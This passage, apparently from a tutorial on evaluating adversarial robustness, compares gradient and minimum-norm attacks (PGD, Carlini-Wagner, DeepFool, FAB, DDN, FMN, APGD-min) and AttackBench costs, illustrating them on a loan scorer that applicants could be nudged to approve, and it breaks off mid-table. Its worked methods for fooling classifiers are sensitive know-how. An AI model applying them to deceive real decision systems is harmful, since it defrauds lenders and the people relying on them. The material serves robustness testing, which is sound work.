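This formula shows why restarts help little when q is tiny. If q = 0.5, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 75% after two runs, but if q = 0.001, it is still below 10% after a hundred.

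Restarts can matter more than extra steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that lengthening an attack to 100 steps lowered one model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%, although this was measured on a subset of 1,000 images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to try random starts at least once and mentions ten as an effective number.

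Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) give a more extreme case in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked a digit classifier trained with logit squeezing, which regularises the model's raw scores. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, a single run of 40 steps of size 0.01 left accuracy at 70.6%. A run of 200 steps of size about 0.2 lowered it to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts of the longer run lowered it to 5.0%. The model had seemed robust mainly because the default 40-step attack was weak.

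*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that using random starting points and giving every input the same number of steps both waste computation. Attacks succeed quickly on some inputs but still fail on others after 2,000 steps. The paper's method therefore gives the hardest inputs lower priority, which finds more adversarial examples for the same total computation.

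With more than two classes, it can be better to change the target at each restart. On a model that sorts applicants into credit grades, an ordinary attack may move towards the grade that looks closest, even if it is out of reach within the budget, and miss another that is reachable. Gowal and colleagues proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, and proved that it always finds the best perturbation on a linear model if the allowed region is convex and every wrong class gets a run. In a million trials on random linear models with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. A model that only approves or refuses applicants has one wrong class, so MultiTargeted has no advantage there.

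### The choice of loss

Cross-entropy can leave an attack with no gradient to follow. If a lender multiplies the curved score by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the applicant's score becomes −220 and the probability of approval falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁶. The loss gradient is proportional to that probability, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, so the gradient's sign is also zero and the attack never moves.

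A loss based on differences between scores avoids this. With s for the model's raw class scores and y for the correct class, the margin loss, which Croce and Hein call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is

$$\max_{i\neq y} s_i - s_y .$$

It is positive exactly when the decision is wrong. For the enlarged loan scorer, it equals the score. The score's gradient at the starting point is (3000, −4000), so the signed step is the same as before.

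Multiplying the scores still multiplies this loss, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides by another difference between scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{i\neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. However, the formula needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for a model that only approves or refuses.

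For such a model, cross-entropy and the margin loss give identical signed steps unless rounding reduces a gradient to zero, because one gradient is a positive multiple of the other. With more classes, the choice of loss has a larger effect. On Croce and Hein's 43 models, the most successful fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Replacing it with APGD while keeping cross-entropy gave 54.00%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy about five times as much as changing the step rule.

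No loss is best for every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but weaker than cross-entropy on some models. Switching from one loss to another during a run produced a stronger attack than either loss alone.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks in the loss that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient, would find significantly higher peaks than PGD, and therefore that a model that withstood PGD would withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

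The conjecture held up fairly well on the models they had trained against PGD. The public leaderboard for their digit classifier listed an accuracy of 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 88.21% by tuning PGD and running it 1,800 times. The listed accuracy for the group's classifier of small colour photos was 45.21%. Tuned PGD lowered accuracy to 44.51%, and combining it with MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.03%.

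These gains are small, but they show that inputs with similar loss values can receive different decisions. At a budget of 0.0458, a difference of 0.0015 in the loan scorer's score separates refusal from approval. Mądry and colleagues' results had already shown this effect, since 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered their digit classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

The conjecture does not hold in general for PGD with standard settings. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 starts on a model trained with a related method, clean logit pairing, and found that for some images only a few starts reached a high loss. The narrow spread of losses that Mądry and colleagues saw was therefore a property of the models they studied, and a tester cannot assume that a new model shares it.

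Later attacks kept PGD's basic update but changed its settings. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, still rank APGD among the best attacks for L1 and L∞ budgets. The most effective split they found for 4,000 queries among several L∞ attacks gave 3,200 to a minimum-norm version of APGD, with more than half of those used for restarts.

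## How do optimisation-based attacks search for the smallest change?

A minimum-norm attack has to change the model's decision while keeping the perturbation small, and these two aims conflict. Optimisation-based attacks differ mainly in how they balance them.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and found them by adding the two aims together. The attacker picks a wrong class t and minimises

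$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\,t),$$

while keeping every feature within its valid range. The loss is low when the model chooses t, and the constant c sets how much the size of the perturbation matters. L-BFGS is the optimiser that does the minimising. It estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, and the version used here can respect limits on each feature.

The result depends on c, the weight on the perturbation's length. On the straight loan scorer, with approval as the target, any c above about 2.77 makes the length penalty outweigh the gain from moving, so the applicant's record stays where it is. Between 2.5 and 2.77 the record moves but stops short of approval. At 2.5 it stops on the boundary, with the shortest possible perturbation, of length 0.044. At c = 1 it goes far past the boundary, with a perturbation of length 0.32. The attacker should therefore look for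 the largest c that still changes the decision. Szegedy and colleagues say to look for the smallest, which must be a slip, because a smaller c allows a longer perturbation.

The method finds the exact smallest change when the loss is convex, as it is for the linear classifier. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so for them it finds only an approximation.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but replaced the loss. Their L2 attack minimises

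$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq t} s_i(x') - s_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Bigr),$$

where s stands for the model's raw class scores. Here c multiplies the term for the decision, so a larger c pushes harder towards the wrong class. This is the reverse of its role in the L-BFGS attack.

The function f measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, f is zero whenever the target's score is at least as high as the others, so only the size of the perturbation then affects the objective. For the loan applicant, f equals −z while the lender refuses and zero once the lender approves.

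A positive κ, the confidence setting, makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ. With κ = 0.1 on the straight scorer, the applicant needs a score of 0.1 rather than zero, and the shortest perturbation grows from 0.044 to 0.064. An attacker might accept the extra length to fool a second model whose boundary lies in a slightly different place. κ should be zero when measuring the distance to the boundary.

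Carlini and Wagner chose this f after testing seven candidates on handwritten digits. With random target classes, it succeeded every time at an average L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but at an average distance of 4.35. Three candidates that used the model's probabilities instead of its scores succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images.

With cross-entropy, no single value of c suits the whole run, because the gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original images and about ½ at the closest adversarial examples. A c large enough to get the attack moving is therefore about half a million times too large when the attack reaches the boundary. Raw scores change almost linearly along the way, so one value of c can work throughout.

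### Keeping features in range

Many optimisers cannot handle limits on the features. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by optimising a new variable w for each feature and setting

$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac12\bigl(\tanh(w_i)+1\bigr).$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the altered feature lies between 0 and 1 whatever value the optimiser gives w.

They compared this tanh substitution with two simpler methods. Clipping the features after every step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the input in a way that the optimiser's updates don't account for. Clipping inside the objective can leave a feature stuck beyond its limit, where the gradient is zero. With the best f, however, the choice made little difference. The average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

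Tanh works poorly for features that sit exactly at a limit, which are common in financial records, such as zero missed payments. A feature at 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* multiplies the rescaled feature by a constant just below 1. If that constant is 0.999999, w starts at about 7.25 or −7.25, and a small change in w changes the feature by only a millionth as much. The optimiser then needs many steps to move the feature noticeably.

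### Too small a c, and too large

The curved scorer shows both ways of choosing c badly. Suppose the attack uses plain gradient descent on δ, without the tanh substitution, with κ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01.

With c = 0.01, the pull back towards the original record balances the push towards approval at about (0.009, −0.020). The score there is −0.117 and the lender refuses. More steps would not help, because this point is the minimum of the objective.

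The smallest c that works is about 0.0236. At that value or above, the objective has its minimum exactly at the nearest boundary point, (0.0147, −0.0472), which is a change of length 0.0495. In theory, then, c cannot be too large on this scorer, but the difficulty is in reaching the minimum.

With c = 2, the first step depends only on the score's gradient, because the perturbation is still zero. It moves the applicant to (0.06, −0.08), where the lender approves, but the perturbation's length is 0.1, about twice the minimum. The function f is now zero, so each later step shrinks the perturbation by 2%. After 26 of these steps its length is about 0.059, still 20% above the minimum because its direction has not changed. One more step leads to refusal, and the step after that moves the applicant far past the boundary again.

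With c = 0.03, just above the threshold, the two terms stay balanced throughout. The attack takes 76 steps to get the loan approved, but the change then has a length of 0.0497, within 1% of the shortest.

Carlini and Wagner describe the same behaviour on digits, and recommend the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. For 70% of their images, this choice gave a perturbation within 5% of the length found with the best c, and for 98% it was within 30%. They find this c with a modified binary search. On the curved scorer, a search that started at 0.01 and doubled c after each failure would fail at 0.01 and 0.02 and succeed at 0.04. Repeatedly halving the gap between the largest failure and the smallest success would then give successes at 0.03 and 0.025 and a failure at 0.0225, closing in on the smallest successful value, 0.0236.

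Each value of c needs a complete run of the optimiser, and the search has to be repeated for every input. Carlini and Wagner's tests used 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps for each. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the attack on handwritten digits and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000 (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, 2018). Adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

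Even with the right c, gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points, none further from the original input than the best adversarial example found so far.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each successful run, it takes the feature whose change contributed least to the new decision and freezes it at its original value. It stops when the L2 attack fails. On the curved scorer, the change in utilisation contributes far more than the change in income, so the L0 attack freezes income first. Lowering utilisation by 0.055 is then enough to change the decision. The attack next freezes utilisation, which leaves no feature to change, so it stops.

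The L∞ norm has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient depends only on the largest change. If utilisation has moved slightly more than income, the size term reduces only the change in utilisation, and the change in income can grow until it is the larger one. The attack can then alternate between the two without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, they lower it by 10% and continue from the current solution.

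### DeepFool

*DeepFool* dispenses with c by treating the model as linear and correcting itself as it goes. It replaces the score with its tangent plane at the current point, moves to the nearest place where that plane reaches zero, and repeats. With two classes, each move is

$$r_k = -\,\frac{z(x_k)}{\|\nabla z(x_k)\|_2^2}\,\nabla z(x_k).$$

This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, extended to several variables. With more than two classes, DeepFool uses a tangent plane to approximate the boundary with each competing class, then moves towards the nearest approximate boundary. An L∞ version moves every feature by the same amount, |z| divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

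On the curved scorer, the first step is the exact solution for the straight scorer. It leads to (0.0264, −0.0352), where the tangent plane gives a score of zero but the true score is −0.042. The gradient there is (−0.168, −4), so the second step is almost entirely a cut in utilisation. It ends at about (0.0260, −0.0456), and the whole perturbation has length 0.0525.

The score at this point is about −0.00001, so the lender still refuses. The curved scorer always lies below its tangent planes, so every step lands slightly short. The paper multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to correct for this. That raises the score to 0.0036 and the length to 0.0536, and the lender approves.

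DeepFool has now reached the boundary, but not at its nearest point. Before the final stretch, its perturbation is 6% longer than the minimum of 0.0495. This is because the first step raised income by 0.0264, when a rise of 0.0147 would have been better. The second step did not correct this, because it took the shortest route from where the first step ended. The rule never measures the distance back to the original record. Once the score is zero, the next move has length zero and the attack stops, even if another boundary point is closer to the original. The DeepFool paper acknowledges that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

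### The fast adaptive boundary attack

Croce and Hein addressed this weakness in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Like DeepFool, their attack, FAB, projects the current point onto a tangent plane, but it also projects the original input onto that plane. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps it near the boundary while drawing it back towards the original input.

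A simplified FAB step gives the original record's projection a fixed weight of one tenth. The original record projects to (−0.0013, −0.0449) on the tangent plane at DeepFool's stopping point. Moving a tenth of the way from the stopping point to this projection gives (0.0232, −0.0456), which shortens the perturbation from 0.0525 to 0.0511. The score falls just below zero, and the next projection corrects that. Repeating the step moves the applicant along the boundary to the point nearest the original record.

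The weight has to be small because the tangent plane is accurate only near the point where it touches the score. If each step went all the way to the original record's projection, income would eventually swing between about −0.003 and 0.027. FAB adjusts the weight at each step, up to a cap, and moves slightly beyond the plane to make crossing the boundary more likely.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, point out that FAB's projections take a relatively large amount of computation, and that FAB becomes slow when there are many classes because it computes a boundary estimate for each one. The second problem does not arise for a lender that only approves or refuses. The paper groups FAB with the Brendel and Bethge attack, which also follows the boundary but starts from an input that the model already assigns to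 another class. For the loan applicant, this could be the record of someone the lender approved.

### DDN: adjusting the budget during the run

Rony and colleagues' decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack keeps a budget ε for the length of the perturbation and changes it after every step, based solely on whether the current point is adversarial. The gradient sets only the perturbation's direction. DDN needs neither a constant c nor a projection onto a tangent plane.

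Starting from the original input x, each step does the following:

$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } x_{k-1} \text{ is adversarial}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$d_k = (x_{k-1}-x) + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L(x_{k-1},\,y)}{\|\nabla L(x_{k-1},\,y)\|_2}, \qquad x_k = x + \varepsilon_k\,\frac{d_k}{\|d_k\|_2}.$$

The attack then clips x_k to the valid range. At the end, it returns the adversarial point closest to the original. Dividing the gradient by its length matters because DDN uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during a run.

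The table follows DDN on the curved scorer, with a starting budget of 0.05, γ = 0.05 and a fixed α of 0.02.

| Step | Budget ε | Income change u | Utilisation change v | Score z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0525 | 0.0315 | −0.0420 | −0.017 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.0551 | 0.0226 | −0.0503 | 0.018 | Approve |
| 3 | 0.0524 | 0.0170 | −0.0495 | 0.012 | Approve |
| 4 | 0.0498 | 0.0149 | −0.0475 | 0.001 | Approve |
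| 5 | 0.0473 | 0.0140 | −0.0451 | −0.009 | Refuse |
| 6 | 0.0496 | 0.0150 | −0.0473 | 0.001 | Approve |

Like DeepFool, DDN changes income too much and utilisation too little in its first step. DDN corrects this because it rescales the whole perturbation at every step. Each gradient step adds a move perpendicular to the local contour of the score, and rescaling then shrinks the old and new parts together, so the influence of the first step fades. The direction stops changing only when the perturbation and the gradient point the same way, as they must at the nearest L2 boundary point.

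Once the direction has settled, the budget alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply it by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975 here, so each pair of steps reduces the budget by only 0.25%, even though each step changes it by 5%. For example, the length falls from 0.0498 to 0.0496 between the adversarial points at steps 4 and 6.

The starting budget affects how many steps are wasted. Rony and colleagues start at 1, which suits their images. For the loan applicant, starting at 1 would take nearly 60 cuts of 5% to bring the budget down to 0.05. Rony and colleagues chose γ so that 100 steps could shrink the budget to the smallest change that an 8-bit image allows. A tester working with loan records would have to repeat that calculation for the scale of the features.

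### FMN: the same idea for other norms

DDN works only for L2. Pintor and colleagues adapted it to L0, L1, L2 and L∞ in their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). DDN always rescales the perturbation to the exact budget, whereas FMN projects it only if it exceeds the budget. They argue that constant rescaling hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few features. For L0, FMN's projection keeps as many of the largest changes as the budget allows and sets the rest to zero.

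FMN also estimates its own starting budget. Let m be the margin loss with its sign reversed, so that m is negative when the decision is wrong. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets

$$\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{m(x_{k-1})}{\|\nabla m(x_{k-1})\|_q},$$

where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The fraction is the distance to the boundary if the model were linear, so the first estimate is exact for the straight scorer. It is too small for the curved one, where FMN has to raise it as it goes.

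After the first success, FMN multiplies the budget by 1 − γ or 1 + γ as DDN does, but it reduces γ during the run so that the swings across the boundary shrink. After each success, it also caps the budget at the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far. Its steps follow the gradient of m instead of the gradient of cross-entropy. The attacker can also start FMN near the boundary, at a point found by a short binary search between the original input and an input of another class.

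*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, and automatically searches for the settings that give the smallest median perturbation on the model under test. It also matches the step to the norm. The original FMN divides the gradient by its L2 length whatever the norm, while HO-FMN takes the best step for the norm in use, which for L∞ is the sign of the gradient. HO-FMN also removes the estimate of the starting budget, because it can require an extra gradient when the attack uses a different loss. In the paper's preliminary tests, the estimate saved queries early on but made little difference to the final result.

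### Letting the weight adjust itself

An attack can also avoid the search over c by keeping the weighted sum and updating the weight as it runs. In optimisation theory, such a weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. At the nearest boundary point, λ is the weight that makes the gradients of the size and decision terms cancel. On the curved scorer, this value is 0.0236, which the binary search over c was also approaching.

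Primal-dual attacks alternate between two updates. One changes the perturbation to reduce the weighted sum. The other raises the weight λ while the model still classifies the input correctly, and lowers it once the attack has succeeded by a clear margin. Both updates happen in the same run, so the attack doesn't have to restart for each value of λ.

Augmented-Lagrangian attacks add a further term, which grows with the square of the distance between the score and zero. This steadies the search, because the attack no longer relies on λ alone to reach the boundary. On the straight scorer, suppose the attack minimises

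$$\|\delta\|_2^2 - \lambda z + \tfrac12 z^2$$

and then subtracts the resulting score from λ. With λ = 0, the minimum has length 0.0407 and score −0.0163, so λ rises to 0.0163. The next minimum has length 0.0438 and score −0.0012, and the one after that has length 0.0440, which is correct to three significant figures. By then λ is 0.0175, close to its final value of 0.0176. An attack on a neural network cannot afford to find each minimum exactly, so it updates λ after only a little progress on the perturbation.

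Scionis and colleagues include both primal-dual and augmented-Lagrangian attacks in their pool of minimum-norm attacks. The primal-dual proximal gradient attack (PDPGD) covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Its proximal step handles the size term separately from the gradient, so the attack can use norms with sharp corners, such as L1. PDGD, a simpler version without the proximal step, covers only L2. The augmented-Lagrangian attack, ALMA, covers L1 and L2.

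### A minimum-norm version of APGD

APGD works within a fixed perturbation budget, so testers had to run it at a series of budgets to find the minimum norm. Scionis and colleagues' 2026 version, APGD-min, keeps APGD's gradient steps but adapts the budget for each input within a single run.

Its budget rule comes from FMN. The tangent-plane estimate sets the first budget. After a success, the budget shrinks towards the length of the best perturbation, and after a failure it expands. These adjustments get smaller during the run.

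APGD-min changes APGD in two ways so that it can work with a changing budget. First, it scales the step size in proportion to the budget, because a step suited to a budget of 0.1 could cross the whole allowed region once the budget has fallen to 0.05. Second, when it halves the step size at a checkpoint, it returns to the closest adversarial example, whereas APGD returns to the point with the highest loss. That point may lie deep inside the wrong class, far from the boundary, which would make it a poor place to resume.

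Scionis and colleagues run APGD-min with either cross-entropy or the DLR loss. Only cross-entropy works for a model with two classes, such as a lender's model that approves or refuses loans.

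## What does each attack cost, and what does the extra computation buy?

An attack's design determines how many queries it makes:

| Attack | Queries per input |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 |
| PGD | 2 × steps × runs |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 × steps × values of c |

After its last step, each run needs one more forward pass to check the model's decision. Mądry and colleagues' 40-step attack with 20 restarts makes about 1,600 forward and backward passes per image. Carlini and Wagner's tests, with 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each, make about 400,000.

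DDN and FMN need no search over c, so they run only once, making two queries per step. On the curved loan scorer, DDN took six steps and 13 queries, including the final check. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 76 steps and 153 queries to reach an almost identical result, even with a well-chosen c.

Query counts weight forward and backward passes equally. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks on language models, counts a backward pass as about twice the computation of a forward one. The difference looks smaller in timings from Cinà and colleagues. On one image classifier, FAB made 362 forward and 1,628 backward passes in 289 seconds, while APGD made 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes in 278 seconds. If the passes account for all of that time, a backward pass took only about 13% longer than a forward one. This is probably because an attack needs the gradient only for the input,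 while training also needs it for the parameters.

Iterations are a much worse unit of computation. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), each step of DeepFool makes one forward and about five backward passes, because the attack needs a gradient for several classes. The version in another library, Foolbox, makes one of each. A limit of 1,000 iterations would therefore allow about 6,000 passes in ART and 2,000 in Foolbox.

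### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code, and ran them mostly with default settings. They attacked five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes, and four for ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 classes. The paper and the AttackBench website both give a total of 815 experiments, but the paper's breakdown, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, adds up to 650.

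A wrapper around the model counts the passes for each image. After 2,000 passes, it returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish running but cannot improve. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example the attack has found.

For fixed-budget attacks, the search for the smallest successful budget also counts towards the 2,000 passes. The search doubles or halves the budget until it has found one that succeeds and one that fails, then repeatedly halves the gap between them. With ten trial budgets, PGD can take only about 100 steps at each.

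The optimality score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which returns the shortest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives one falling curve for the real attack and one for the best attack. If A is the area under a curve, the score is

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}},$$

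where ρ₀ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy down to zero. Both areas run from a budget of zero to ε₀. (The AttackBench paper prints the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ₀, which must be a slip, since that accuracy is zero for the best attack. Scionis and colleagues print the formula correctly.)

Suppose a lender's model classifies four applicants correctly, and an attack finds these perturbations:

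| Applicant | Shortest found by any attack | Found by this attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Here ε₀ is 0.06. Because the model classified every applicant correctly, the area under each curve equals the average distance, with distances above 0.06 counted as 0.06. The area is 0.030 for the best attack and 0.035 for this one, so the score is (0.06 − 0.035)/(0.06 − 0.030) = 0.025/0.030, or 83%.

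The score is sensitive to the hardest input. If applicant D's nearest adversarial example were at 0.30 and the attack found it, the score would rise to 98%, even though the attack would do no better on B and C. Scores are therefore easier to compare between attacks on one model than between models. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better.

### What the attacks scored

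The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Scores, success rates and pass counts are averages over the five classifiers, while the times are for the slowest one. The success rates count perturbations of any size.

| Norm | Attack (code) | Success rate | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | FGSM (TorchAttacks) | 97.6% | 62.9% | 40 | 20 | 7.9 |
| L∞ | PGD (AdvLib) | 100% | 93.2% | 1,000 | 990 | 281.8 |
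| L∞ | APGD (original) | 100% | 97.5% | 775 | 755 | 711.5 |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner (ART) | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 | 2,314.4 |
| L∞ | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 98.3% | 46.8% | 129 | 128 | 64.1 |
| L2 | Fast gradient method (CleverHans) | 97.6% | 37.9% | 41 | 20 | 28.1 |
| L2 | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 98.6% | 40.6% | 256 | 255 | 21.2 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.6% | 81.8% | 913 | 912 | 261.5 |
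| L2 | DDN (AdvLib) | 100% | 92.9% | 998 | 998 | 278.0 |

Under L∞, APGD used about 1,530 passes, 25 times as many as FGSM, and scored 97.5%, compared with 62.9% for FGSM. FGSM's success rate was already close to 100%, so most of the extra computation went into finding shorter perturbations. FGSM's pass counts are consistent with trying 20 budgets and computing a new gradient for each. Reusing the first gradient would have cut its total from 60 passes to 22.

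DeepFool stops when it crosses the decision boundary, so it leaves most of the 2,000 allowed passes unused. Its L2 score ranged from 0.9% to 67.2% depending on the classifier. DDN used nearly all of its passes and never scored below 83%.

The L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack made about 1,960 passes and scored no better than FGSM, but Cinà and colleagues' cap of 2,000 passes puts it at a particular disadvantage. Most implementations take 10,000 steps by default and repeat them for several values of c. The cap covers the entire search and is 0.5% of the passes that Carlini and Wagner's own settings would use. The attack is therefore a poor choice when few passes are allowed, but we can't tell from this result how it would do with many more.

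The low L∞ scores in the table also come from the benchmark's list of worst performers, which gives the weakest implementation of each attack. This doesn't affect FGSM, which scored the same in all five libraries that offer it. AdvLib's version of Carlini-Wagner averaged 63.0%, almost the same as ART's, but its results varied far more. On one defended classifier it scored 94.9% in 265 seconds, while ART's scored 81.1% in 2,314 seconds. On another it scored 0.6% despite succeeding on every image, so its perturbations there must have been far too large.

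Other attacks varied just as widely between libraries. APGD's L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with ART. By default, ART starts from five random points instead of one, so it runs out of queries before it can try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version used the DLR loss.

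Running time depends even more on the code. On the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the original APGD took 711.5 seconds and scored 99.0%, while AdvLib's version took 263.7 seconds and scored 97.9%. AdvLib is the only library that can search for a different budget for each image in a batch. When Cinà and colleagues ran the five leading L∞ attacks on one image at a time, all took between 8.8 and 12.4 seconds.

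Some scores for attacks with low success rates cannot be right. On one defended classifier, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made a single forward pass and computed no gradient, so its 7.6% success rate can only come from images the model already got wrong. By the definition, its score should be zero, but the paper lists 63.2%, above FGSM's 60.3%. The rankings are more reliable for attacks such as APGD, PGD and DDN, which succeeded on every image, than for ART's Carlini-Wagner attack, which failed on one in seven.

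### Dividing queries among several attacks

AttackBench tests attacks one at a time, but a tester can run several and keep the shortest perturbation for each input. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among seven minimum-norm attacks. Their options included random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes, with at most 1,000 queries per run.

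Their method is greedy. It begins with no attacks and considers every way of giving one run more queries, in units of 100. It then chooses the increase that improves optimality most per added query, and repeats this until the queries run out or nothing helps. The score is AttackBench's, averaged over 17 classifiers. For L∞, the method produced these allocations, which include restarts and aimed runs:

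| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-min with DLR loss | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| APGD-min with cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

Almost all of the second 4,000 queries went to restarts of APGD-min, and most of the third 4,000 went to PDPGD, an attack of a different kind. Under L2, DDN received no queries at any level, although AttackBench had ranked it first for that norm. An attack is credited only where it improves on those already chosen, so a strong attack can be redundant.

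Scionis and colleagues then tested the allocations on 13 classifiers not used to choose them, and compared the results with AutoAttack, a standard fixed sequence of four attacks. AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and interpolated to get a curve. The third column below counts the models on which the 12,000-query allocation did at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve, and the fourth counts those on which it did at least as well at the single budget AutoAttack normally uses. The last column is the average over the 13 models.

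| Norm | Optimality, 4,000 → 12,000 queries | At least as good, whole curve | At least as good, usual budget | Fall in robust accuracy, 4,000 → 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% → 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| L2 | 98.83% → 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 0.5 points |
| L∞ | 99.29% → 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.1 points |

The gains from extra queries flatten first under L∞, where tripling the queries lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Running every L∞ attack in the pool to its limit would take about 60,000 queries per image, but the first 4,000 found nearly all the vulnerable images the pool could find. Under L1, the extra queries still exposed a noticeable number of vulnerable images.

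AutoAttack remains the better choice for a single L∞ budget. Robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under the 12,000-query allocation, and AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image, depending on the model. It uses more queries on robust models because it stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds, which happens less often on those models. Its advantage in queries disappears if the tester wants the whole curve, since each additional budget needs another run.

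The query totals leave out the computation needed to build the allocations, for which Scionis and colleagues had to run the full pool of attacks on the 17 classifiers. All these attacks follow gradients, so more queries may not help against a model with masked gradients.

A small number of queries can still settle some comparisons, because more queries can only lower a model's measured robustness. If a lender's new model already looks less robust after 4,000 queries than its current model does after 12,000, at every perturbation budget, the lender can reject the new model without running the other 8,000.

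### Paying for the attack during training

Adversarial training multiplies an attack's computation because it runs the attack on every batch in every epoch. An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass. An attack with K steps adds K more of each, so FGSM doubles the number of passes and ten-step PGD multiplies it by 11. Over 100 epochs on 50,000 images, FGSM adds 10 million passes and ten-step PGD adds 100 million. The Carlini-Wagner attack, at 400,000 passes per image in each epoch, would add 2 trillion.

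In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network with more than twenty methods to test whether training with less computation necessarily produces weaker models. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. FGSM-RS-CS and LIET are improved forms of one-step training. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training.

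| Training attack | Training time (seconds) | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
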